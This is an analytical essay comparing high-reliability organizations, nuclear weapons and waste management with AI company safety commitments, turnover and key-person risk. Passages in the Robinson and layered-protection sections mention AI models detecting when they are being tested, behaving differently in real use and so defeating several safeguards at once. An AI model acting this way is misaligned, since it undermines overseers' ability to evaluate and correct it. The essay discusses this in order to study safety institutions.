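| Tight coupling | Dams | Nuclear power plants |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines | Universities, research firms |

Complex, tightly coupled systems have what Perrow called normal accidents. He meant that the accidents are built into the system, not that they happen often. His main example was Three Mile Island, where a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, whether or not it had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling.

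Perrow also thought that such systems need two incompatible kinds of management. People on the spot must be free to investigate and improvise because the systems are complex, but everyone must also follow central orders immediately because the systems are tightly coupled. Carriers partly solve this problem, since their crews follow a strict hierarchy in routine matters but let authority shift to people on the deck when events move quickly. But a flight deck has more slack than a reactor, because officers can wave off a bad approach and let the pilot try again if the plane has enough fuel.

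### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using declassified archives on US nuclear weapons. The weapons were a favourable case for high-reliability theory because the people handling them were disciplined and intensively trained, there were many backups, and no accident had ever started a nuclear war. If the theory was right, the archives should have contained few serious close calls, and the military should have learned from them. Sagan instead found many, and organizations had often played them down or blamed individuals.

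One false alarm happened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring fault set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to fighter aircraft armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove towards the runway flashing his headlights to stop them taking off.

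A backup caused another close call. The US Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so the crew could report whether the base had been destroyed if the radar went silent. In January 1968 a bomber on this mission caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with nuclear bombs aboard. If it had hit the base, commanders could have lost the radar and its backup at the same moment, which would have looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

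Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better. He thought individual common sense did more to prevent disaster than the design of the system. But a defender of high-reliability theory could reply that the theory recommends that people on the spot stop an operation when they see an error, as the officer at Volk Field did. The event can therefore be seen as a failure of the system or as its last safeguard working.

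Decades without an accidental nuclear war don't settle the matter either. If the chance of one had been 1% in every year from 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, to 1993, the world would still have had about a 64% chance of avoiding one for all 44 years. A clean record is much stronger evidence when people have repeated the dangerous operation many times. For example, 250,000 landings without a single aircraft lost to a wrong setting are strong evidence that the rate of such losses was below about 1 in 80,000.

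Perrow's theory explains why careful people still have accidents, but it doesn't easily explain why aircraft carriers and air traffic control have so few. It is also hard to refute, because its supporters can always say that the accident has not happened yet. High-reliability theory explains how people catch thousands of ordinary errors, but it is hard to use it to tell a safe organization from a lucky one when the failure in question is extremely rare. *High reliability organizations* (2019) asks whether any arrangements consistently reduce accidents or whether the ideal is "more chimera than reality". One way to find out is to introduce such practices and measure what happens.

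### Can people build reliability on purpose?

Hospitals have tried this more than most organizations. Their best-known attempt aimed to reduce infections from catheters in large veins, which can kill intensive care patients. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost et al., 2006) covers 103 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan. Doctors had to follow five simple steps, such as washing their hands and removing catheters that patients no longer needed. Nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step, much as a junior sailor can stop flight operations on an aircraft carrier. Each unit regularly received its own infection figures.

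The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months, and the median fell from 2.7 to zero in three months. But the study had no control group, so it could not show how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

An English programme modelled on the Michigan one suggests that much of the improvement may have happened anyway. Bion and colleagues (2013), in *'Matching Michigan'*, introduced similar measures to groups of intensive care units at different times. In adult units, the average infection rate fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 patient-days with a catheter, but it did not fall faster after staff received the training. The researchers thought the improvement was probably part of a wider fall in hospital infections that was already under way.

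Other hospitals have tried to change the whole organization. Cincinnati Children's Hospital trained staff in error prevention, had leaders oversee safety more closely, and set up teams to investigate the causes of serious events and share what they learned. *Quality Improvement Initiative to Reduce Serious Safety Events* (Muething et al., 2012) reports that serious safety events fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per 10,000 adjusted patient-days. The study compared one hospital with its own past, and the hospital introduced several measures together, so the study can't show which of them worked.

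The hospital evidence makes it plausible that organizations can deliberately become more reliable, at least where harm happens often enough to measure. It is much weaker evidence that copying all five principles causes the improvement. Reliability can also disappear quickly. APSF (2003), an anaesthesia safety newsletter, describes the crew of the US submarine Greeneville as going from high to low reliability within hours in 2001, when the submarine hit a Japanese fishing vessel and killed nine people. The sonar operator and a technician failed to question their commander, although their jobs required it.

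### Would these practices work in an AI company?

Carriers change their technology cautiously. In 1987 operators of sophisticated radars still logged data with grease pencils, and the Navy changed a procedure only after some unit had shown that a new one worked better at sea. This way of operating took decades to develop. When jets and angled decks arrived after the Second World War, crews had to relearn their procedures on the job. Rochlin and colleagues expected the Soviet Navy, which was fitting out its first large carrier, to need several training cycles of two or three years each to approach Western performance, and to lose lives along the way unless it was remarkably lucky.

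A frontier AI company may release a new model every few months, so its staff may still be learning how one model fails when the next one comes out. The Berkeley studies show that highly skilled organizations can avoid trial and error, but they don't show that an organization can become that skilled without trial and error.

AI companies also mix research with operations. Perrow classed research firms as loosely coupled systems because a failed experiment usually leaves time to stop and think. That stops being true when researchers test AI agents that can reach the internet. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 began as a test of hacking ability, so the experiment was a hazardous operation. Staff who think of such work as research may take fewer precautions than people who know they are running something dangerous.

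Safety researchers disagree about how far the older lessons apply. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the high-reliability findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is so new that it needs an entirely new approach to safety, but they draw mainly on systems safety, which studies how people, organizations and machines interact. In that field, reliability and safety differ, because an accident can happen even when every part works as intended. A model could pass all its tests and its sandbox could meet its specification, yet the two could still be dangerous together. Kroll and colleagues refuse to consider hypothetical future AI as a danger in its own right, so their confidence in the older lessons does not extend to errors that would leave no chance to try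 again.

The practices should transfer best to work that AI companies repeat thousands of times with quick feedback, such as running agents, monitoring them and protecting models from theft. OpenAI's new rule on pausing an activity after a severe alert resembles the Navy's flight-deck rule, which works partly because it protects people who stop an operation by mistake. An AI company would need to give its staff the same protection. AI safety researchers also move between companies, a little like chief petty officers moving between ships, but confidentiality limits what they can take with them.

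Slow feedback is the greatest obstacle to managing long-term risk without foresight. An aircraft carrier crew learns within seconds that a landing has gone wrong, but a lapse in an AI company's monitoring could go unnoticed for years. The company would then not meet Rochlin's condition that people quickly see and criticize a decline in safety.

### Robinson and the dispute over gradual deployment

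David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI's safety team around the beginning of October 2026, nonetheless thinks that AI needs safeguards more like those in high-reliability industries such as nuclear power and aviation. In three and a half years at the company, he helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026) summarizes the essay in The Atlantic in which he makes this argument.

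Robinson criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and strengthens its safeguards in response. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. He wants redundant layers of protection and careful planning, so that one person's inevitable mistake can't cause a disaster. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he also doubts the present approach because the industry has not defined alignment, let alone mastered it, and because models are getting better at detecting when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in real use.

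OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that the company also said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. OpenAI did slow the development of Astra and cancel the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which supports its claim about holding models back. But it can keep capability within safe limits only if it knows what they are, and in July it misjudged them.

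The case for gradual deployment is stronger than Robinson's account suggests. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) argues that releasing increasingly powerful systems one after another gives people and governments time to adapt and lets the company learn from real use. OpenAI had some evidence for this. *Lessons Learned on Language Model Safety and Misuse* (2022) reports that people had misused its GPT-3 model in ways the company had not expected, or had not expected to be so common, including spam for dubious medical products. Wildavsky recommended resilience for this kind of danger because it was hard to predict, easy to survive and useful to learn from.

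The method works as long as failures are visible, recoverable and similar enough to later ones that the organization can learn from them. Robinson mostly worries about cases where these conditions fail. For instance, if models behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, a company can't learn much from a clean test. A new model might also be so much more capable than the last that its first serious failure is too large to recover from.

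Layers of protection are weaker when they can fail together. If three safeguards each fail once in 100 times, and they fail independently, all three will fail together only once in a million times. But if something defeats all three at once in one case out of 1,000, the overall failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, however good each safeguard is alone. A model that can recognize tests might defeat several safeguards at once. An extra safeguard can also create a new danger, as Sagan's example of the bomber over Greenland shows.

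Nuclear engineers know which physical events they are trying to prevent. AI companies can't yet describe misalignment that precisely, but some useful layers of protection don't require them to. A company can disconnect a test environment from the internet, have a separate team watch the test, and give that team the power to stop it. These precautions need to start before a model's release, since a more gradual public release would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident.

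## What does a long time horizon demand of an institution?

An aircraft carrier's crew can stay reliable partly because they learn about their mistakes at once. Todd La Porte, one of the Berkeley researchers who studied carriers, later turned to hazards that outlast everyone who manages them, such as plutonium and radioactive waste. His 1996 article with Ann Keller, *Assuring Institutional Constancy*, describes the conditions an organization needs to keep a commitment for that long. *Institutional Strain and Precarious Values in Meeting Future Nuclear Challenges* (La Porte, 1998) applies those conditions to the plutonium division of Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico.

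### What constancy means

La Porte defines institutional constancy as "faithful adherence to a mission and its operational imperatives" while society and institutions change. An organization may change its technology and structure if that is necessary to honour the original commitment in spirit. A company could therefore remain constant while rewriting its safety policy every month, and it could break its commitment without changing the policy if it cut the funding needed to carry it out.

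Governments and companies mostly manage by trial and error in small steps, or "muddling through." The National Research Council's *Long-Term Institutional Management of U.S. Department of Energy Legacy Waste Sites* (2000) recounts La Porte and Keller's argument that nuclear waste needs more constancy than this approach can supply.

Errors can come to light very late. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers often tried to clean polluted groundwater by pumping it up and treating it, hoping to finish within a few years. They had not allowed for solvents that barely dissolve in water, and at many sites the job will take decades or centuries.

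Early feedback can also mislead. A company that drops a safety check saves money and staff time immediately, while the harm, if there is any, may come years later. Until then, managers who judge by results will think they were right to drop it. If the harm is a catastrophe, the first clear evidence that they were wrong comes too late to use.

### La Porte and Keller's conditions

La Porte and Keller list eight conditions for constancy, four concerning the will to keep a commitment and four the practical means of keeping it. To see how far Los Alamos met them, La Porte spent time at its plutonium facility over about a year and interviewed more than 110 people. He scored the division separately on its traditional research and on a new mission, rebuilding up to 50 plutonium cores a year for nuclear warheads. Scores range from 0, meaning the condition was absent, to 5.

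| Condition | Research | Rebuilding cores |
|---|---|---|
| **Will** | | |
| Formal goal of keeping to the spirit of the original agreement | 4 | 2 |
| Senior leaders who state the commitment strongly and call on staff to keep it | 3 | 1 |
| Norms that support persistence across generations | 3 | 1 |
| Vigorous reinforcement from regulators and watchdog groups | 3 | 3 |
| **Means** | | |
| Administrative and technical capacity, with rewards for using it | 3 | 0 |
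| Resources for passing knowledge to the next generation | 2 | 0 |
| Support for analysing future impacts | 3 | 0 |
| Ability to detect and remedy early signs of failure | 1 | 2 |

The same division scored reasonably well on one mission and very badly on the other. La Porte was not surprised, because nobody had asked or paid Los Alamos to plan its production work for the long term. Constancy seems to belong to a particular mission more than to an organization as a whole. So an AI company's years of support for good safety research are only weak evidence that it will keep monitoring its models for years.

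The list rests on limited evidence. La Porte admits that there has been little systematic study of the subject, and the scores are one observer's judgement. To test the list properly, researchers would have to follow many organizations for decades and check whether those that met more of the conditions kept more of their commitments.

### How AI companies measure up on paper

Anthropic publishes enough to compare with most of the conditions. Its charter formally commits it to developing AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, and Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is the first of a promised annual series measuring its progress. But the charter is very broad, and the more specific promises have changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate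 safeguards. When Anthropic (2026) announced the February rewrite, it called the policy a "voluntary framework". No law required the earlier version either, but the new description is a weaker promise. The company's critics and defenders dispute whether it kept to the spirit of the original.

The leaders do state their commitments in public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it. He also proposes principles for legislation, including outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Such a law could help meet the condition about outside reinforcement, because it would bind his successors as well as him.

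Outside pressure can also do harm. At Los Alamos, attention from the government and the University of California was mostly punitive, and staff expected punishment if they reported problems. La Porte thought an organization handling dangerous materials should clearly reward people for reporting errors, including their own. Anthropic's published policy on reporting noncompliance and preventing retaliation addresses part of the problem. But protecting people who report a broken rule is easier than rewarding them, and outsiders would need to see how the company decides pay and promotion to know whether it rewards them.

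It is too early to judge whether any AI company has norms that persist across generations. Anthropic is young and revises its policy often, but it publishes marked-up copies, so new employees can see what changed. The skill of applying the rules is harder to pass on. Los Alamos's weapons designers relied mainly on informal apprenticeship before they set up formal teaching for their successors.

Anthropic does best on analysis and early detection. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues at length, in numbered claims, that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as the models having stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. An appendix describes how the company monitors its own use of the models, along with important limitations.

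That monitoring is meant to detect misbehaving models, but La Porte and Keller's condition also requires someone to notice when the institution itself is falling short. Anthropic's archive of roadmap goals helps with this. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal method for getting past its own safeguards on chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of meeting the target date of 1 January 2027, but it completed the goal on 6 October 2026.

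All this evidence comes from the company's own publications, and a company can meet every condition on paper while its staff behave differently. La Porte could observe meetings and talk to technicians, but nobody seems to have published a comparable study from inside a frontier AI company.

### Planning for the institution to fail

The opposite approach is to assume that institutions will not be constant. The National Research Council took this view when it studied how the US Department of Energy would look after land contaminated by nuclear weapons production. The department expected that 109 of its 144 sites would probably never be clean enough for unrestricted use. It planned to rely on monitoring, maintenance and institutional controls, such as fences, guards and legal limits on land use, for as long as the hazards lasted. The council found no convincing evidence that such measures were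 reliable over the long term, and it gave one of its findings the heading "Institutional Controls Will Fail".

The council thought that even organizations that start out strongly committed to safety tend to become less vigilant. Before the Exxon Valdez ran aground, for example, the Coast Guard had cut costs, and its staff on duty were not bothering to monitor the weaker radar they still had. Organizations under financial pressure protect what they see as their core work, and monitoring looks like a waste of money if it has never found anything. At a waste storage site near Niagara Falls, building a planned protective cap would have removed 13 of the sampling points closest to the waste, so a leak would have travelled further before anyone noticed.

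Laws don't last reliably either. Congress passed the carefully negotiated Nuclear Waste Policy Act in 1982 and, according to the National Research Council, made at least two major changes to it within ten years, with little debate. Congress also transferred the clean-up of one group of contaminated sites to the Army Corps of Engineers. The Department of Energy must take back each site two years after the Corps finishes, although it now has little say in how the Corps does the work.

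The council therefore recommended, other things being equal, removing the contamination over isolating it, and isolating it over depending on people to keep watching it.

US regulations also limit how much planners may depend on institutions. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Assurance requirements* (2006), operators of certain nuclear waste sites should maintain active controls for as long as is practicable, but their calculations of whether the waste will stay isolated may not count on those controls for more than 100 years after disposal. They must also use both natural and engineered barriers, and most of the waste must remain removable for a reasonable time after disposal. The Code's *Institutional requirements* set a similar 100-year limit for land disposal of less dangerous waste. At the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in New Mexico, the rule on *Passive institutional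 controls* lets planners count on permanent markers to reduce intrusion for several hundred years at most, and never lets them assume that markers will keep everyone out.

These rules don't require anyone to predict which institution will fail or when, so they would work equally well whether or not the operator foresaw its next crisis. If AI companies planned in the same way, the evidence argument would matter less, because less would depend on a company's foresight about itself.

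The order of preference translates fairly easily to AI. Removing the contamination corresponds to training a model without a dangerous ability, or not training it at all. Isolation corresponds to sealed test environments and strong protection against theft. Frontier AI companies depend heavily on the option the council liked least, which is monitoring a capable model every day and paying for that monitoring every year.

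Limited credit could also apply to AI companies. Suppose a company argues that a model is safe partly because staff monitor it. A regulator could let the company rely on the monitoring in its safety argument only until a set date, unless an outside auditor confirmed that the monitoring was still funded and working. The company would then have to show what would happen if the monitoring stopped.

The National Research Council also noticed that technical risks get more scrutiny than institutional ones. Engineers assessing a high-level waste repository must consider any event with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in 10,000 years. Nobody applies that standard to the institutions that look after a site, so relying on people can look safer than it is. A safety report that analyses a model's possible failures in detail but assumes the company will carry on as normal has the same weakness.

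The comparison with nuclear waste has limits. Unlike plutonium, a model can be deleted, but it can also be stolen and copied, and AI systems become more capable every few months. Rock can contain waste for a very long time without human upkeep, but there is no known equivalent for an AI system much smarter than people. The closest would be a model that reliably behaves well without supervision, which alignment researchers are still trying to build.

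The 100-year limit doesn't transfer directly either. It would treat a promise that an AI company has to keep for only five years as fully reliable. But the council found cases where vigilance or constancy had declined within a decade, and an AI company with frequent upheavals could stop honoring a commitment much sooner. Still, "will fail" is too pessimistic as a forecast for the next few years. The council also found that some arrangements had worked better than others over periods of up to a century, and these tended to have stable funding, effective public oversight and incentives suited to the job.

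### A simple model of survival

A little arithmetic shows how quickly repeated crises can wear down a commitment. Let h be the probability that a company has a break, meaning a serious internal crisis, in any given year. Let s be the probability that a particular commitment survives a break. The company loses the commitment in a given year only if a break happens and the commitment does not survive it, which has probability h(1 − s). The probability that the commitment lasts T years is then:

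(1 − h(1 − s))^T

Suppose h is 0.3, or about one break every three years, and s is 0.7. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured either. The model also assumes that breaks are independent, so one crisis doesn't change the chance of another.

| Inputs | Yearly chance of losing the commitment | Survives 5 years | Survives 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0.3, s = 0.7 | 9% | 62% | 15% |
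| Halve h to 0.15 | 4.5% | 79% | 40% |
| Raise s to 0.9 | 3% | 86% | 54% |
| Do both | 1.5% | 93% | 74% |

A commitment that usually survives a crisis still probably won't last 20 years. With these numbers, raising s from 0.7 to 0.9 helps more than halving the number of crises, because it cuts the chance of losing the commitment in a crisis by two thirds, from 30% to 10%. Only halving that chance would have the same effect as halving the number of crises. The better choice depends on which improvement is easier to make, and it may well be easier to write down who takes over a safety budget than to stop founders from falling out.

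The independence assumption matters more over long periods. Suppose half of companies have a 50% chance of a break each year and the other half have a 10% chance, averaging 30%. About 6% of commitments would then last 20 years, compared with less than 0.1% if every company had a 30% chance. Nearly all the surviving commitments would be at the lower-risk companies, so the industry average would be a poor guide to any one company.

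The model also leaves out commitments that companies drop without any crisis, as Anthropic did in February 2026. If a commitment has a 10% chance each year of ending because of competition or cost-cutting, on top of the risk from breaks, its chance of lasting five years falls from 62% to 37%. Without any internal crises, the chance would still be only 59%, so crises may be the smaller part of the problem even if the disruption argument is correct.

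### How long is the horizon for AI?

How long an AI company must keep its promises depends partly on when decisive systems arrive, such as AI that can take over AI research. Forecasts of that date changed sharply in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecast when AI would be so good at coding that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had earlier left OpenAI over safety, moved his median date for such AI from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

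In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in November that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development by a substantial amount. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

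The forecasters' main reason was an estimate by METR, the nonprofit evaluator, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. Less than three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of the forecasters' own model, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November.

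Anthropic published a similar judgement on the same day. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amended prospectus in which the company said it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic based this judgement on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on observations of current ones. The day before, it had said that its newest released model did not seem to meet the threshold.

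If these forecasts are right, some of the most important promises need to last only a year or two, which makes them easier to keep. With the survival model's original inputs, a commitment has an 83% chance of lasting two years and a 15% chance of lasting 20.

A short horizon also leaves less time to repair the damage from a crisis. Six months without a head of safety would take up a quarter of a two-year horizon. Or suppose the company has a 50% chance each year of restoring a commitment it has lost. Over many decades, the commitment would be in force about 85% of the time, which might be acceptable for a hazard that builds up slowly. But if the commitment lapses in 2026 and the decisive year is 2027, there is a 50% chance that it will still be missing that year.

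Promises that let a company put off most of the work are especially risky. Under the November forecasts, a superhuman AI researcher could arrive before July 2027, OpenAI's deadline for supplying the computing power it pledged to Superalignment.

However, planning only for a short horizon would be unwise. The same forecasters changed their minds considerably within three months, and they could be wrong again. They also want companies to pause or slow down. If governments or companies pause or slow AI development, safety researchers will have more time, but the promises will have to last longer, including the promise to stay slow while rivals may be tempted to speed up.

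The consequences of both nuclear waste and AI may last for generations. *Nontechnical Issues in Waste Management* (Hebert, Rankin and colleagues, 1978) divided the future of nuclear waste into the first 100 years, the next 600 and everything after that. For each period, it considered what institutions might need to do and how likely they were to do it. AI companies could ask the same questions about the years before decisive systems arrive, the period when people first depend on them, and the long period after that. In the first period, a company mainly has to test its models and be willing to stop. Later, someone has to be able to detect and correct mistakes in systems that much of society relies on, quite possibly after the company that built them has changed owners or closed.

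## How much of an AI company's safety work depends on a few people?

Whether a safety commitment survives an internal crisis depends partly on who leaves and what the company loses with them. Key-person risk is the harm an organization would suffer if one or a few particular people left, died or were removed. An AI company's safety work can face this risk because it depends on someone's authority or on knowledge that nobody has written down, or because colleagues would follow that person out.

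According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI's Superalignment team depended on Sutskever's authority to get computing power. A team can also depend on unwritten knowledge, for example if only one researcher can tell which strange test results are harmless. The letter in which OpenAI employees threatened a mass departure in November 2023 showed how much a company can depend on loyalty, though fear and money also motivated the people who signed it.

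A company can give a successor formal authority in a day, but the successor may need years to acquire the predecessor's unwritten knowledge, and the predecessor's colleagues may never be as loyal to anyone else.

### Founders and chief executives

Economists measure how much a leader matters by studying deaths and serious illnesses, which mostly happen for reasons unrelated to how the organization is doing. Comparing a team before and after its leader resigns is a poor way to measure this, since people often resign because things are already going badly, as Leike did.

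*Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide, 2013) compares young Norwegian firms whose founders died, more than 500 founders in all, with similar firms whose founders lived. On average, a founder's death reduced a firm's sales by about 60% and its jobs by 17%, and the firms had not recovered four years later. The effect was larger when the founder was highly educated.

The 60% figure is probably far too high for an AI safety team. The founder of a small firm may be its owner, manager and best salesperson, and the heirs may not want to run it. When a safety team loses its leader, the company can still pay the staff and appoint a replacement. But the effect was larger for educated founders, which suggests that expertise is hard to replace, and safety research depends heavily on expertise.

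Illness is a cleaner test in one respect, because the same person usually comes back. In *Do CEOs Matter?* (2020), Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon studied nearly 13,000 Danish firms and compared years when the chief executive was in hospital with years when the same person was at work. Long hospital stays reduced the firm's operating return on assets by about one percentage point. The effect was larger in growing firms and in industries that rely on skilled staff. They found no similar effect when other senior executives went into hospital.

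That last result seems reassuring about the loss of a safety chief, and OpenAI's warning about Astra, issued while safety systems had an interim head, is consistent with it. However, the Danish study measured profit and investment, which a chief executive affects more than anyone else. A head of safety could have little effect on profit but still strongly influence whether the company delays a dangerous release. The study also covers temporary absences, when colleagues can postpone decisions or call the executive in the hospital, so it probably understates the effect of losing someone permanently.

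Neither study can measure dependence on loyalty. A founder who dies doesn't start a rival company and hire the best half of the staff.

### Leading scientists

Safety researchers are more like scientists than like the owners of small Norwegian firms. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) followed the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. The co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and stayed lower. The decline depended more on how close a co-author's research topics were to the dead scientist's than on whether the two had worked in the same place. Azoulay and his colleagues inferred that the co-authors had mainly lost a source of ideas.

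If AI safety works the same way, losing a leading researcher would also slow down people at other companies who work on the same problem. But a researcher who only changes employer can keep contributing ideas to the field if the new employer lets them publish. The co-authors' loss was fairly small, but it excludes the dead scientist's own work, which stopped entirely.

People can also become less productive after losing a colleague, because they keep their own skills but lose a partnership that made those skills more productive. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell (2018) used tax and patent records to follow American inventors whose co-inventors died early. Eight years later, the survivors' patents, weighted by how often others cited them, were down 15%, and their earnings were down 4%.

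This matters for how OpenAI ended several of its safety teams. Transferring people to other teams keeps their individual knowledge in the company, but it can break up partnerships much as a death does. The damage should be smaller, since former partners can still talk and some may keep working together informally. Still, a count of the safety researchers who stayed at a company would not show this loss.

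Losing a leader can also help a field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined what others published in the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely between 1975 and 2003. After a death, papers by the scientist's collaborators fell by about a fifth. Papers by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by about 8%, and a disproportionate number of these became highly cited. In a field where collaborators wrote a quarter of the papers, the effects on the number of papers would roughly cancel out.

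The newcomers drew on different earlier research. They had apparently been reluctant to challenge a field's leader, and they were less likely to enter fields where the star's surviving collaborators controlled journals or research funding. So a company whose safety agenda reflects one person's convictions might gain something from a change of leader, especially if those convictions were wrong.

But newcomers to a field of biology can apply for their own grants, so a scientist's death opens the field to anyone with a good idea. A newcomer to AI safety who wants to test ideas on the most capable models needs a company's permission and its computing power. After Superalignment ended, OpenAI's executives decided where the resources went. A departure from a frontier company therefore mostly benefits whoever the remaining executives prefer.

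### When people leave together

Anthropic began when a group of researchers left OpenAI. Dario Amodei left in December 2020, and Contrary Research counts 14 other researchers who eventually followed, including his sister Daniela. He later said the group believed that models would keep improving with more computing power and that this would not be enough to make them safe. He added, "We really trusted each other and wanted to work together."

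Leaving in a group makes practical sense. In *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008), Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda studied leading Wall Street stock analysts who changed employers. Their performance dropped immediately and stayed lower for at least five years, and the drop was largest for those who went to a weaker firm or moved alone rather than with colleagues. If the same is true of safety researchers, a respected leader who resigns has a reason to recruit the rest of the team, and the team has a reason to accept.

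When safety staff leave a company as a group, it loses people, knowledge and partnerships all at once. If they keep working together elsewhere, the loss to safety work as a whole may be smaller than if they had resigned one by one and scattered.

Anthropic is now exposed to the departure of a few people, as OpenAI was in 2020. The Week's *Anthropic's multibillionaire founders* (2026) notes that seven former OpenAI employees lead the company, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, also identifies seven co-founders. If each had an independent 10% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that all seven would still be there after five years would be about 2.5%. Either each was much less likely to leave than that, or their decisions are linked, so that each stays partly because the others do. Linked decisions make a group very stable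 until something divides it, and then several people may leave at once.

Many of the other staff have probably stayed for the money. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). The same day, Palazzolo wrote in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that many employees were about to become millionaires, if not billionaires. People who no longer need a salary can leave more easily, including over a point of principle, but it is too early to tell whether these employees will.

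### Ordinary turnover

Most people who leave a company are neither founders nor stars, and turnover overall is weakly related to performance. *Turnover Rates and Organizational Performance* (Park and Shaw, 2013) combined 110 independent samples and found a correlation of −0.15 between the two, which means that differences in turnover account for only about 2% of the differences in performance. *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance* (Hancock et al., 2013) found an even weaker average correlation, −0.03, with large differences between settings.

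These are correlations, and they may partly reflect people leaving because the organization is failing. The averages also give every departure equal weight. If one researcher in a team of 20 does work nobody else can do, a turnover rate of 5% could be trivial or disastrous, depending on whether that researcher is the one who leaves.

Park and Shaw's breakdown by type of exit is more useful. Voluntary resignation rates had a correlation of −0.15 with organizational performance and layoff rates −0.17, but dismissal rates only −0.01, probably because employers mostly dismiss people who do poor work. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, however, it accused them of mishandling information, not of doing bad research. The average for dismissals is a poor guide to how much losing them affected the company's safety work.

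The meta-analyses give some reason to doubt that high turnover alone ruins safety work, and so do the aircraft carriers, whose crews change constantly. But the underlying studies measured outcomes such as sales, productivity and customer satisfaction. A safety team's most important output may be an objection it raises once every few years, which would hardly affect any of these measures.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

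Tacit knowledge is skill or judgement that people acquire through practice and cannot fully put into words. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that nuclear weapons depend on it. They interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories, who simulated explosions with elaborate computer programs. Because the programs were approximations, designers needed years of experience, including with live tests, to judge when to trust the results.

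MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at how long other countries took to build a bomb once they knew it was possible. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, yet the Soviet programme needed about four years after the war to test a copy. Britain's own bomb took about five years, even though British scientists had worked on the American project. The two sociologists concluded that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the world might partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons, and anyone who wanted them would have to do something like reinvent them.

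One possible objection is that the Soviet Union and Britain spent much of that time producing plutonium, which depends more on factories than on judgement. This objection doesn't apply to a later American case, because the factories there had already made the product. *Nuclear Weapons* (US Government Accountability Office, 2009) describes how the government tried to resume production of Fogbank, a classified material used in a warhead. The government had kept few records of how workers made the material in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left.

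According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Fogbank* (2009), even the experts had not known that the original process relied on an impurity in one of the ingredients. A modern cleaning step removed the impurity, and the new material didn't work until researchers found out why. Even thorough interviews with the retired staff could not have revealed the impurity's role.

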